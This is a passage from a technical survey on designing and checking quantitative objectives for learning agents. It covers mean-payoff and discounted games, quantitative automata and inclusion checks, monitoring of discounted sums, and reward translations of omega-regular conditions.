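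Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, quote a bound of

(6m/(1 − γ)) · ln(n/(1 − γ))

rounds for a game with n states and m moves. This is polynomial if γ is fixed, but it can be exponential in the length of the input if γ is very close to 1. Policy iteration is nevertheless fast in practice.

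### How hard these games are

If a state's value is at least 2, a memoryless strategy for Max proves it, and a computer can check the proof quickly by finding the worst loop that Min can still reach. If the value is lower, a strategy for Min proves that. Deciding whether the value is at least 2 is therefore in both NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP, the corresponding class for no-answers. Few natural problems are known to be in both classes without also having a known polynomial-time algorithm.

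Until recently, the best general algorithms were pseudopolynomial or used random choices to run in subexponential time. In March, Ohlmann (2026) reported in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that nobody had a deterministic subexponential algorithm. This changed in the autumn. Dorfman and Zwick report, in a note added just before publication, that OpenAI has announced a quasipolynomial algorithm, with running time n raised to a power of log n. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reach a similar bound by a different method that also covers games that include chance.

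These proofs are very new. OpenAI's are among 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that three of them have already been withdrawn, all from the group without computer-checked proofs. Even if the results hold, whether a polynomial algorithm exists remains an open question. The results matter more to theory than to a designer. Soleymani and Farina's bound is exp(O(log³ d)) in the typical case, where d is the number of unknowns. For 1,000 states, that would be about 10¹⁴³ steps even if the hidden constant were 1.

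#### Why hard games are rare

Two results from October 2026 help explain why policy iteration is fast in practice. Both use smoothed analysis, which measures how long an algorithm takes after a small random change to a worst-case input. Asadi and colleagues let an adversary choose the graph and give each move a weight between −1 and 1, then add a small amount of independent random noise to every weight. They prove that a variant of policy iteration solves the resulting game in expected polynomial time. The variant runs policy iteration at discount factors that approach 1, beginning with 0.63, 0.86 and 0.95, and has a fallback that limits the number of rounds.

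The proof uses the fact that a game is hard only if it has near-ties. If one move is better than another by a tiny amount, telling them apart takes a discount factor extremely close to 1, as in the button example with its horizon of 15 billion steps. Noise makes such near-ties unlikely. For a move between states of equal value, the probability that it falls short of optimal by more than 0 but less than δ is at most 2δφ, where φ is the highest density of the noise. If the noise is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, φ is 50, and the probability of a nonzero shortfall below 0.0001 is at most 1%.

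A 2011 claim that mean-payoff games can be solved in smoothed polynomial time turned out to be wrong. A 2024 result covered only games in which every state has the same value, and it bounded the running time only with high probability, so the average could still be enormous if the rare bad cases were slow enough. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, independently extended the analysis to all graphs.

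A designer who chose the weight 0.3 would usually accept 0.3001, so smoothed analysis, which adds small random noise to the weights, is a reasonable model of hand-written rewards. However, its guarantees don't extend to environments with random moves. Asadi and colleagues cite a proof that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs even with such noise.

### Chance instead of an opponent

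The limitation concerns policy iteration and not MDPs in general, since linear programming solves every finite MDP in polynomial time. Suppose the machine needs a repair with probability 0.1 each time it is *hot* and otherwise cools down by itself. The expected weight of a step from *hot* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. The unknowns in the linear program are the long-run shares of steps in which the agent stays in *slow* (x₁), changes gear (x₂), is in *fast* (x₃) and is in *hot* (x₄). The program maximises

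2x₁ + 6x₃ + 0.6x₄

under the conditions that no share is negative and

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1;
- x₂ = 0.1x₄, because the machine must leave *slow* as often as it enters it;
- x₃ = x₂ + 0.9x₄ and x₄ = x₃, for the same reason.

The solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1/21 and x₃ = x₄ = 10/21, which gives an average of 3.14. Since x₁ is 0, the optimal policy always changes gear. The same method works for any finite MDP in which the agent can reach every state from every other. If some moves are irreversible, the program needs extra variables to record where runs settle.

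For a discounted sum, value iteration is often simpler. It starts from any guess and repeatedly applies

v(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′)·(r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′))

where the sum runs over the next states s′. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the error to about half a percent of its original size. As γ approaches 1, the discounted optimum also becomes optimal for the limit average, but the number of rounds increases.

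#### Worst case and expectation

The two ways of scoring a policy now disagree about the machine:

| Policy | Expected average | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in *slow* | 2 | 2 |
| Always change gear | 3.14 | 1 |

If the probability of a repair is p, changing gear gives an expected average of (7 − 4p)/(2 + p), which is above 2 exactly when p is below 1/2. A designer who knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.3 therefore doesn't need the worst-case policy, because changing gear is best throughout that range.

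An agent with memory can get close to both optima. It runs fast for K steps and then checks its average. If the average is below 1.9, it returns to *slow* at the next repair and stays there for about 9K steps before trying again. The worst average while running fast is about 1, and (1 × K + 2 × 9K)/10K = 1.9, so even a hostile environment can't push the limit average noticeably below 1.9. If the environment never causes that repair, the machine stays in the fast loop, where it averages 3.5. When repairs are random with p = 0.1 and K is large, the average almost never falls below 1.9, and the expected value is close to 3.14. Neither memoryless policy in the table gets close to both optima, so a designer who wants both has to allow the agent a step counter.

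### A condition that must keep recurring

Every objective discussed so far has an optimal strategy that needs little or no memory. When the designer combines a numeric objective with a condition that must hold infinitely often, an optimal strategy may not exist, or may need much more memory.

Suppose a different machine either works (weight 1) or undergoes service (weight 0) at each step, and must be serviced infinitely often. Service every k steps gives a limit average of (k − 1)/k, so a longer interval is always better, as with the server penalised for every grant. To reach 1, the agent has to make service ever rarer, for example by servicing the machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average is then 0.99 after 1,000 steps, with 10 services, and 0.99998 after a million steps, with 20.

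No deterministic strategy with finite memory can do this. With m memory states, the agent eventually repeats a loop of at most m steps. The loop must contain a service, so the average is at most (m − 1)/m. The schedule 1, 2, 4, 8, … needs an unbounded counter. Bloem and colleagues give the same schedule for the server.

With a discounted sum, no strategy is optimal, even with infinite memory. A first service at step t lowers the sum by γᵗ, and the agent can always reduce the total loss by postponing every service by one step, but the loss never reaches 0. With a limit average, an agent that may randomise can come close to the best value without memory. For example, an agent that chooses service with probability 0.001 at every step has an average of 0.999 and is serviced infinitely often with probability 1, though no fixed number of steps is certain to contain a service.

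#### Mean-payoff parity games

The general form of this problem allows any omega-regular condition and an opponent. Researchers usually write the condition as a parity objective, which gives every state a whole number called its priority. A play satisfies the objective if the smallest priority it visits infinitely often is even. In the example, service has priority 0 and work has priority 1, so the objective requires service to occur infinitely often. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that this format is general enough because deterministic parity automata can express every omega-regular objective, and the product of a game with such an automaton is a game with a parity objective.

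In a mean-payoff parity game, Max has to satisfy the parity objective and, subject to that, maximise the limit average. Bloem and colleagues' result about near-optimal servers holds for all these games, including those with lexicographic weights. For every ε > 0, some finite-memory strategy has a value within ε of the optimum.

In the service example, such a strategy repeats a cycle of many working steps followed by one service. If a service took d steps instead of one, with K working steps between services, the average would be K/(K + d), so an error of at most ε would require K to be at least d(1 − ε)/ε. For d = 5 and ε = 0.01, K must be at least 495.

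The choice of ε determines how often the machine gets serviced, so the designer should not treat it as only a setting for numerical accuracy. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises K from 495 to 4,995, which improves the score by less than 1% but makes the machine wait about ten times as long for each service. If the real machine would break down in that time, the designer should put a maximum interval between services into the automaton or give overdue service a negative weight. For example, with a maximum interval of 500 steps and one-step services, an optimal strategy exists again and needs only a counter up to 500.

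The algorithms for these games are slower than those for mean-payoff games alone. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games*, by Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, removed the exponential factor in earlier methods' running times, but its algorithm's running time still depends on the size of the weights. OpenAI's release also contains a preprint that claims a quasipolynomial algorithm, which would remove that dependence too.

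## Checking the objective before an agent is given it

The optimal strategy shows what an objective rewards in one particular environment. A designer can also examine the automaton on its own, and five questions about it are especially useful:

| Question | Standard name | Why a designer asks |
|---|---|---|
| What is the highest value of any behaviour? | Nonemptiness (does some behaviour reach a given threshold?) | A surprisingly low maximum suggests conflicting requirements or a weight with the wrong sign |
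| Does every behaviour reach a given threshold? | Universality | If so, a pass mark at that threshold excludes nothing |
| Does one objective never exceed another? | Inclusion | A simplified reward may overvalue some behaviours |
| Do two objectives agree on every behaviour? | Equivalence | Rewriting the automaton may have changed the reward |
| Does every behaviour have the same value? | Constant function | If so, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer anything |

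For a deterministic limit-average automaton, the highest value is the largest mean weight of any loop reachable from the initial state, and the lowest value is the smallest such mean. Karp's algorithm finds the largest mean. If the two values are equal, the objective is constant.

A constant objective is easy to write by accident. Suppose a robot gets 1 for picking up a box, −1 for putting it down, and 0 for everything else. Every loop contains as many pick-ups as put-downs, so every behaviour has a limit average of 0. The same weights guide the agent under a discounted sum, where picking up the box immediately and keeping it is worth 1.

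These questions cover all words, including some that the environment cannot produce. To exclude those words, the designer can ask the same questions about the product of the automaton and the environment.

### Comparing two objectives

Suppose a designer wants to replace a detailed reward with a simpler one, so that the agent has fewer automaton states to deal with. The simple reward should never rate a behaviour higher than the detailed one does. If both are deterministic limit-average automata, the designer can check this in three steps:

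1. Run both automata side by side on the same word, which gives an automaton whose states are pairs.
2. Give each transition the simple reward's weight minus the detailed reward's weight.
3. Look for a loop with a positive mean within reach of the initial pair.

If there is such a loop, a behaviour that repeats it for ever gets a higher average from the simple reward, and the difference is the loop's mean. If there is none, no behaviour gets a higher average, because moves outside loops don't affect the average.

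Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, in *Quantitative Languages*, give an example with a motor that accepts the commands *on*, *off* and *slow*. The weights are amounts of energy, and both automata start in OFF:

| Automaton | State | *on* | *off* | *slow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | OFF | 10, to ON | 0, stays | 10, to ON |
| Simple | ON | 2, stays | 10, to OFF | 10, to OFF |
| Detailed | OFF | 10, to ON | 0, stays | 5, to SLOW |
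| Detailed | ON | 2, stays | 10, to OFF | 5, to SLOW |
| Detailed | SLOW | 5, to ON | 5, to OFF | 1, stays |

Because these weights are costs, the simple automaton overvalues a behaviour when it charges less than the detailed one. The check therefore subtracts the simple weights from the detailed ones. Four pairs of states are within reach:

| Detailed state, simple state | *on* | *off* | *slow* |
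|---|---|---|---|
| OFF, OFF | 0, to ON, ON | 0, stays | −5, to SLOW, ON |
| ON, ON | 0, stays | 0, to OFF, OFF | −5, to SLOW, OFF |
| SLOW, ON | 3, to ON, ON | −5, to OFF, OFF | −9, to SLOW, OFF |
| SLOW, OFF | −5, to ON, ON | 5, to OFF, OFF | −9, to SLOW, ON |

Only moves out of SLOW have positive weights, and those weights are at most 5. A loop must enter SLOW as often as it leaves, and each entry contributes −5. No loop therefore has a positive mean weight, so the simple automaton's long-run average penalty is never lower than the detailed one's.

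Comparing the weights step by step would not have been enough. For *slow* followed by *on* forever, the simple automaton's weights are 10, 2, 2, … and the detailed one's are 5, 5, 2, …, so the detailed automaton has the higher weight at the second step even though the averages are equal.

The check fails if the simple automaton gives the move from ON to OFF a weight of only 4. The differences along the loop that alternates *on* and *off* are then 0 and 6, with a mean of 3. The average weight for this behaviour is 7 in the simple automaton and 10 in the detailed one. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the change would be harmless under the supremum, because every behaviour except staying off for ever still has a peak of 10 in the simple automaton.

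A failed check shows that an agent might exploit the difference between the automata, but does not prove that it will. Both automata assign zero energy use to leaving the motor off, so an agent that only minimises energy would never alternate the commands. A passed check does not prove that the reward is right either, because both automata may contain the same mistake.

The check takes little computation. Two automata with 30 states each and eight letters have a product with at most 900 states and 7,200 transitions, so Karp's algorithm needs about 6.5 million steps. For a discounted sum, the designer searches the same product for a run whose differences have a positive discounted sum. Running the check in both directions shows whether the two automata are equivalent.

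### When an automaton can guess

The same method works if the simple reward is nondeterministic, because the product contains all of its runs. It fails if the detailed reward is nondeterministic, because each run of the product then includes only one of the detailed reward's runs, and another of those runs may have a higher value.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK*, summarise how hard the five questions are. For deterministic automata, all of them take polynomial time under every aggregator in the table below. For nondeterministic automata, the costs are:

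| Aggregator | Highest value | Universality, inclusion and equivalence | Constant function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum, supremum, limit inferior, limit superior | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Limit average | Polynomial time | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Discounted sum | Polynomial time | Open, but PSPACE-complete if 1/γ is a whole number | PSPACE-complete |

A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms for it can take exponential time. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer in every case.

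The highest value is easy to find because one good run establishes it. To show that some word falls below a threshold, an algorithm has to find a word on which every run falls below it. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player writes the word without seeing which transitions the other player chooses.

Testing an automaton only on words that end in a repeating pattern can mislead. Consider the automaton that scores a server by the share of grants to its better-served client. On every such word this share is at least 1/2, because one of the clients must get at least half of the grants in the pattern. But if the server alternates between the clients in blocks of doubling length, both shares have a limit inferior of 1/3, as in the earlier example with the letters a and b, so the value of the word is 1/3. The conference version of *Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee,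 Doyen and Henzinger) contains essentially this example. Repeating patterns are a better guide for automata that use the limit superior of the averages. *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) proves that the values of words with repeating patterns come arbitrarily close to the lowest value of any such automaton.

A designer who needs a nondeterministic reference can use a stricter test, called simulation. One player writes the word and chooses the simple reward's transitions, and the other answers each move with a transition of the detailed reward. If the second player can always make the detailed reward's value at least as high as the simple reward's, inclusion holds. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this test is in both NP and coNP for limit averages and discounted sums.

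Simulation can fail even when inclusion holds. Suppose both automata compute the better-served client's share, but the detailed one picks the client to count in the first step and the simple one in the second. Each word gets the same value from both automata. In the game, however, the first player can wait for the detailed automaton's choice, have the simple automaton count the other client, and give that client all later grants. *Strategic Dominance* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2024) defines a relation weaker than simulation but stronger than inclusion for the four aggregators in the first row of the table. It requires that for every strategy for making the simple automaton's choices, some strategy for the detailed automaton does at least as well on every word. The paper's algorithm for checking this relation can take doubly exponential time.

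### The open case of discounted sums

Chatterjee and colleagues show that if one discounted-sum reward gives some behaviour a higher value than another reward does, a finite beginning of that behaviour is enough to prove it. After that beginning, the first reward's lead is too large for the second to overcome, whatever happens next. A program that checks longer and longer beginnings will therefore find any such behaviour, but it will never stop if there is none.

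To make the search finite, the program has to keep track of how far each run lags behind the best one. It measures this lag in units of the next step's discount. If the weights of two runs differ by d in one step, their lag changes from x to

(x + d)/γ

and the program can drop any run whose lag exceeds (V − v)/(1 − γ), where V and v are the largest and smallest weights. With γ = 1/2 and whole-number weights, x + d doubles at each step, so the lag stays a whole number. Only finitely many lags are small enough to matter, and a search that stores them needs polynomial memory. As *Automata-Based Quantitative Verification* notes, inclusion is at least PSPACE-hard under every one of these aggregators, so the memory requirement is essentially the best possible.

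This argument works whenever 1/γ is a whole number, but such discount factors are 1/2 or less, which gives an effective horizon of at most two steps. With γ = 0.9, each step multiplies the lag by 10/9, which can keep producing new fractions indefinitely.

Much of the difficulty is already present in a simpler problem, the target discounted-sum problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence of given weights has a discounted sum of exactly t. For the weights 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.4, sums that start with 0 are at most 2/3 and sums that start with 1 are at least 1, so the target determines the first weight. Subtracting this weight and dividing by 0.4 gives the target for the rest of the sequence. Starting from t = 0.5, the next targets are 1.25, 0.625 and 1.5625. The twelfth is about 0.787, which lies between 2/3 and 1, so no sequence has the sum 0.5. For other values of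 t, the targets might never repeat or fall between 2/3 and 1, and the procedure would then never end.

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2015) identifies this puzzle as the main obstacle to deciding universality and inclusion for discounted-sum automata. The puzzle was still open in September 2026, according to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), which solves a stochastic counterpart.

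In practice, the designer rarely needs an exact answer. With γ = 0.99 and weights between 0 and 1, all steps after the first 917 together add at most 0.01 to the discounted sum. An algorithm can therefore decide inclusion up to any chosen tolerance, a result that Cano, Henzinger and colleagues recount in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026).

### Pass marks and rounding errors

Sometimes a designer wants to set a threshold, such as "at least 90% of steps are good", rather than rank behaviours. If the behaviours that meet the threshold form an omega-regular condition, the designer can use the ordinary tools for yes-or-no specifications. With limit averages and discounted sums, those behaviours may not form an omega-regular condition.

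Suppose each letter a has weight 1, each b has weight 0, γ is 0.9, and the pass mark is 1. To judge the rest of a word, an automaton would have to remember how much is still missing, divided by the discount applied to the next letter. This amount starts at 1. After a b it is 1/0.9 = 1.11, and if an a follows, it becomes 0.11/0.9 = 0.12. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a word on which the outcome stays undecided forever and the missing amount never takes the same value twice, so no finite set of states can track it. Their proof covers every rational γ between 1/2 and 1.

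The problem disappears if the pass mark is isolated, meaning that every behaviour's value differs from it by more than some fixed margin. For a discounted sum, all the steps after a certain point together contribute less than the margin, so an automaton can determine whether a behaviour passes after a fixed number of steps.

For a deterministic limit-average automaton, the proof uses groups of states that can all reach one another. Every run eventually stays in one such group, and the run's value lies between the smallest and largest average weights of the group's loops. Every number in that range is the value of some run. An isolated pass mark must therefore lie outside all these ranges, so whether a run passes depends only on the group in which it settles. Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether the same is true of nondeterministic limit-average automata.

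In the simple motor automaton, both states belong to one group with loop means from 0 to 10, so no pass mark in that range is isolated. In the server automaton that gives 0 for ever after a missed deadline, all behaviours that never miss a deadline have values between 1 and 2. A pass mark of 0.5 is therefore isolated, and exactly these behaviours pass.

An isolated pass mark also tolerates small errors in the weights. If each weight is wrong by at most ε, the limit average, infimum, supremum, limit inferior and limit superior each change by at most ε. Even if every weight of the server automaton were wrong by 0.4, a pass mark of 0.5 would still separate the same two groups of behaviours.

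Without isolation, even a tiny error in a weight can change whether a behaviour passes. Suppose the pass mark is a limit average of 1, with weight 1 for each good step and 0 for each bad one. A behaviour with one bad step in every thousand averages 0.999 and fails. If someone enters the weight for good steps as 1.002 instead of 1, the same behaviour averages about 1.001 and passes.

If each weight is off by at most ε, a discounted sum with discount factor γ can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each weight can change the value by 0.1.

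### What a finite beginning can refute

As with the monitor described earlier, a finite beginning of a behaviour refutes the claim that the behaviour's value is at least v only if no continuation reaches v. Boker and colleagues call an objective safe if every false claim of this kind has a finite beginning that refutes it. An objective is live if, for every behaviour whose value is below the highest possible, there is at least one false claim that no finite beginning refutes. Infimum and discounted-sum automata are always safe.

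Chalupa and colleagues give an example of an unsafe automaton, which computes a device's average power. A run that stays in low-power mode forever has value 2, but after any finite number of low-power steps, a continuation with value 4 is still possible. The claim that the low-power run has a value of at least 3 is therefore false, but no finite prefix of the run refutes it.

The safety closure of an objective gives each behaviour the highest value that its finite beginnings never rule out. To compute it for a limit average, an algorithm finds the highest value attainable from each state, uses these values as weights, and takes their infimum along the run. Boker and colleagues prove that every objective is the minimum of its safety closure and a live objective.

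For the server with a deadline and a penalty for unneeded grants, the safety closure is 2 if the server never misses a deadline and 0 otherwise. The live part is the long-run average the server would have if missed deadlines had no effect. The designer can check these parts in different ways. A monitor can detect a missed deadline as it happens, but determining the average requires analyzing the whole policy.

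A liveness check can also expose a mistake in the reward. If a deterministic limit-average objective is live, the agent can still get the highest value from every state it can reach, so no finite series of errors lowers the best value it can get. If the designer wanted some harm to lower that value permanently, they have left out the state that should record the harm.

Checking safety and checking liveness both take polynomial time for deterministic automata. For nondeterministic automata, checking liveness is PSPACE-complete under every aggregator in the table. Checking safety is trivial for the infimum and the discounted sum, and takes at most exponential memory for limit averages.

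### The QuAK tool

Chalupa and colleagues present QuAK, the Quantitative Automata Kit, as the first general tool for analysing these automata. This C++ program reads an automaton from a text file in which each line gives the letter, weight and two states of one transition, so the simple motor automaton would take six lines. QuAK supports the infimum, the supremum, their limit versions, and both versions of the limit average, but not the discounted sum that most learning agents use.

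QuAK reduces every question to finding the highest value or checking inclusion. The 2025 version can also return a word that explains its answer. When QuAK finds the highest value, the word is a behaviour that attains it. When an inclusion check fails, the word is a behaviour to which the first automaton assigns a higher value than the second does. This helps a designer more than a plain "no" because the word may show which transition has the wrong weight.

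Chalupa and colleagues tested the new features on individual components, on random inputs and against existing programs. These tests check correctness but do not show how large an automaton QuAK can handle. The team's goals for future work include scaling to large state spaces and supporting discounted sums.

### From one behaviour to a whole policy

A policy in a random environment produces many behaviours, and a designer may want to know their average or worst value. *Quantitative Language Automata* adds another aggregator that combines the values of all the words a system can produce. The result could be, for example, a server's expected or worst response time over all runs.

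A reward designer can usually compute these values efficiently. A finite-memory policy in a known finite MDP creates a finite-state Markov chain. If the automaton is deterministic, the designer can compute its expected value on that chain in polynomial time under every aggregator in the table. If the automaton is nondeterministic and each word takes the value of its best run, computing the expected value is undecidable for limit averages. For discounted sums, it is at least as hard as the universality problem, which is open.

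The designer cannot assume that some permitted behaviour attains the computed value. For the machine that must be serviced infinitely often, the discounted sums with γ = 0.9 come arbitrarily close to 10 without reaching it. Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues handle this by computing the value over the safety closure of the set. The closure also contains the behaviour that never stops for service, because any finite beginning of it could still be followed by infinitely many services. The algorithm therefore returns 10.

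### Monitoring the agent while it runs

A designer who doesn't know the environment well enough to analyse a policy can monitor the agent instead. Cano and colleagues study monitors that check, for each step t, whether a discounted sum centred on t lies in a target interval. The sum can include past and future weights, and the past and the future each have their own discount factor. If the sum includes only the present and the future, it is the discounted sum that the agent collects from step t onwards.

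An exact monitor may have to wait indefinitely. If the target is a sum above 5 and the total so far is 4.99, tiny later weights determine the outcome. Cano and colleagues prove that no fixed delay is long enough for every run, and that exact monitoring is impossible with finite memory.

They therefore allow either verdict when the sum is within ε of the interval's boundary. For sums without past weights, the monitor can then always decide after τ further steps, where τ is the smallest whole number with

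d·γ^(τ+1)/(1 − γ) ≤ 2ε

and d is the difference between the largest and smallest weights. With weights between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the delay is 43 steps for γ = 0.9 and 687 steps for γ = 0.99.

A monitor that checks only the sum from the first step needs one running total, but one that checks the sum from every step may have up to τ undecided totals at once. Cano and colleagues prove that no encoding can reduce this number in the worst case. Their proof requires weights that can take any value in an interval. An automaton has finitely many weights, so a finite-state monitor is possible, but it may be very large. For example, with two weights and a delay of 43 steps, the last 43 weights can form 2⁴³ sequences, about 9 trillion.

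Real data can be less demanding than the worst case. On records of power use in Google data centres, with a discount factor of 0.9 in both directions, most verdicts came with fewer than 60% of the available totals in use, and usage never exceeded 80%.

Estimating an expected sum is harder, because chance affects the weights that the monitor observes. Cano and colleagues consider the discounted sum in which each weight is replaced by its expected value given the history before it. Watching the same run for longer does not remove the error, because only a few steps have much influence on a discounted sum. With weights between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of error, their bound for the sum from a single step approaches ±3.1, although the sum must lie between 0 and 10. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

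## Turning the objective into a training reward

Once the designer has checked the objective, an agent has to learn from it, usually in an environment with unknown transition probabilities. In most methods for yes-or-no conditions, the designer translates the formula into an automaton, forms its product with the environment, puts rewards on the product's transitions, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The simplest reward is 1 whenever the automaton enters an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

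Replacing a condition with a reward works only if maximising the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the condition. Alur and colleagues formalise this requirement as an optimality-preserving translation, which is a computable function that takes the states, actions, initial state, labelling function and condition, and returns a reward specification. The function isn't given the transition probabilities, but whatever they are, every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the condition. Some policies that are optimal for the condition may be suboptimal for the reward. A reward of 0 everywhere fails the requirement because every policy is optimal for it, including those that aren't optimal for the condition.

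### Why no discounted reward means "reach the goal"

Suppose an agent must eventually reach a goal and has two actions. The first reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second succeeds with probability 0.01 on each attempt, and the agent can repeat it without limit. Repeating the second action reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the better choice.

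Now let the agent receive 1 on arrival, discounted by γᵏ if the trip takes k steps. With γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 0.9γ = 0.891, and the second is worth

0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ) ≈ 0.497

The agent therefore learns the less reliable action. Raising γ above about 0.9989 makes it learn the more reliable one. But if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the threshold rises to about 0.9999. For any γ the designer picks, a small enough success probability makes the agent learn the less reliable action again.

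Alur and colleagues prove that no other reward machine solves the problem, whatever its discount factor. Their proof uses the four-state MDP described earlier, in which action a₁ may lead to a dead end and action a₂ leads to a waiting state. Here p is the probability that a₁ reaches the goal, and q is the probability that the agent stays in the waiting state at each step. The designer has to fix the machine and γ without knowing p and q, and the proof then chooses those two numbers to defeat the design:

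1. If p and q are both 1, a₁ reaches the goal and a₂ never does. The machine must therefore give a₁ a higher discounted sum than a₂, by some amount D.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all later rewards together are worth at most D/2.
3. If q is slightly below 1, the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t, so the value of a₂ can rise by little more than D/2.
4. If p is slightly below 1, the value of a₁ hardly falls. Action a₁ still has the higher value, although it now reaches the goal with probability p and a₂ reaches it with probability 1.

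The argument doesn't depend on the number of states in the machine, so adding memory doesn't help. It applies even to rewards that depend on the entire history. A small change gives the same result for safety conditions such as "never enter the dead end".

### Repairs that depend on an unknown number

A designer can also change the environment the agent learns in, as long as a program can still simulate the changed version without knowing the probabilities. The product with an automaton is the simplest change of this kind. Alur and colleagues describe a method that also adds a final state to the product. Each time the run reaches an accepting state, it moves to the final state with probability 1 − λ on the next step. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the final state. A run that keeps visiting accepting states reaches it with probability 1, and a run that makes only a few visits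 probably doesn't.

How close λ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose the condition is □◇b, and one policy satisfies it with probability 0.5 and otherwise never visits b. A second policy never satisfies it, because after each visit to b it has a 1 in 10 chance of falling into a dead end. With λ = 0.99, the first policy reaches the final state with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.09, so they are ranked correctly. But if the chance of falling is 1 in 1,000, the second policy makes about 1,000 visits to b before it fails, and its probability of reaching the final state rises to 0.91, above the first policy's 0.5.

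Another method in the survey uses two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and have the discount factor γ₁. All other states give no reward and have a factor γ₂ that is closer to 1, so that long gaps between visits to accepting states reduce the value only slightly. Alur and colleagues show that an ordinary algorithm with the single factor γ₂ can handle this. Wherever γ₁ should apply, the simulator ends the run with probability 1 − γ₁/γ₂ and multiplies the reward by γ₂/γ₁ to compensate. For factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it ends the run with probability 1/11 and multiplies the reward by 1.1. This conversion leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The factors are hard to choose because they too must exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities. In practice, designers pick a large value without knowing whether it is large enough.

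### What limit averages can translate

Under the limit average, "eventually reach the goal" needs an automaton with two states. It gives weight 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. A run's limit average is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected value equals its probability of success. In the example with two actions, the values are 0.9 and 1, however long the second action takes. Swapping 0 and 1 gives a reward for safety, which is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. Both rewards pass the test for an optimality-preserving translation.

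The objective □◇b, which requires b to occur infinitely often, is harder to turn into a reward. The obvious reward, which gives weight 1 to every step with b and 0 to the others, can favor the wrong action. Suppose one action leads to b at every step with probability 0.9 and to no b at all with probability 0.1, while another always leads to b once every 100 steps. The second action satisfies □◇b with probability 1 rather than 0.9, but its expected limit average is only 0.01, compared with 0.9 for the first.

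Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine that reads only labels has this weakness. Such a machine must give any loop in which b holds at every step a higher average than any loop in which b never holds. Otherwise, the wrong loop would be optimal in an environment that offers a choice between the two. Because the machine has finitely many simple loops, the averages of the two groups differ by at least a fixed amount. The machine also has a state from which it can follow a loop without b or take a route that starts with b and returns to the same state. A behaviour that repeats the loop a million times for each trip along the route still satisfies the condition, but its average is almost the same as if b never occurred. An action with a 0.999 chance of leading to b at every step can therefore have a higher value, even though it is less likely to satisfy the condition.

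### Paying the agent to keep to a routine

The proof left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can for every omega-regular condition.

The machine needs memory. In one example, a car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and it must visit the station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits both end up staying put for ever, so a reward without memory gives them the same limit average, even if the transition probabilities are known.

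The construction uses end components, which are parts of the product where the agent can stay forever and can reach any state from any other. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in one end component and visits all of its states infinitely often. An end component is accepting if visiting all of its states infinitely often satisfies the condition.

If the agent received 1 for every step inside an accepting component, it could collect the full reward without satisfying the condition. For example, if a component consists of a state with b and a state without it, the agent could stay in the second state for ever. Le and colleagues therefore use smaller components in which each state has only one permitted action. An agent that keeps to these actions cannot avoid any of the component's states, so it satisfies the condition with probability 1. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step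 while the agent keeps to the permitted actions, and 0 for ever once it deviates. In the earlier example, the action that produces b once in every 100 steps now receives 1 at all 100 steps of its loop. Its limit average is therefore 1, which beats the action that succeeds with probability 0.9.

This version requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. To remove that requirement, Le and colleagues let the machine record every transition of the product that has occurred so far. The machine rewards the agent for following a routine that appears accepting from this record. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until a transition not yet in the record occurs. A routine may look accepting only because one of its possible outcomes has not happened yet. If the agent follows the routine forever, that outcome will occur with probability 1, and the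 record will then change.

The drawback is the size of the machine. The product for the round trip in a five-cell corridor had 15 pairs. With two actions and five conceivable next cells for each pair, there are 150 conceivable transitions, and the machine needs a different state for each set of transitions, or about 10⁴⁵ states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton for the condition. In many environments this knowledge is easy to supply, for example because a robot cannot skip a cell.

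### The best policy or the whole ranking

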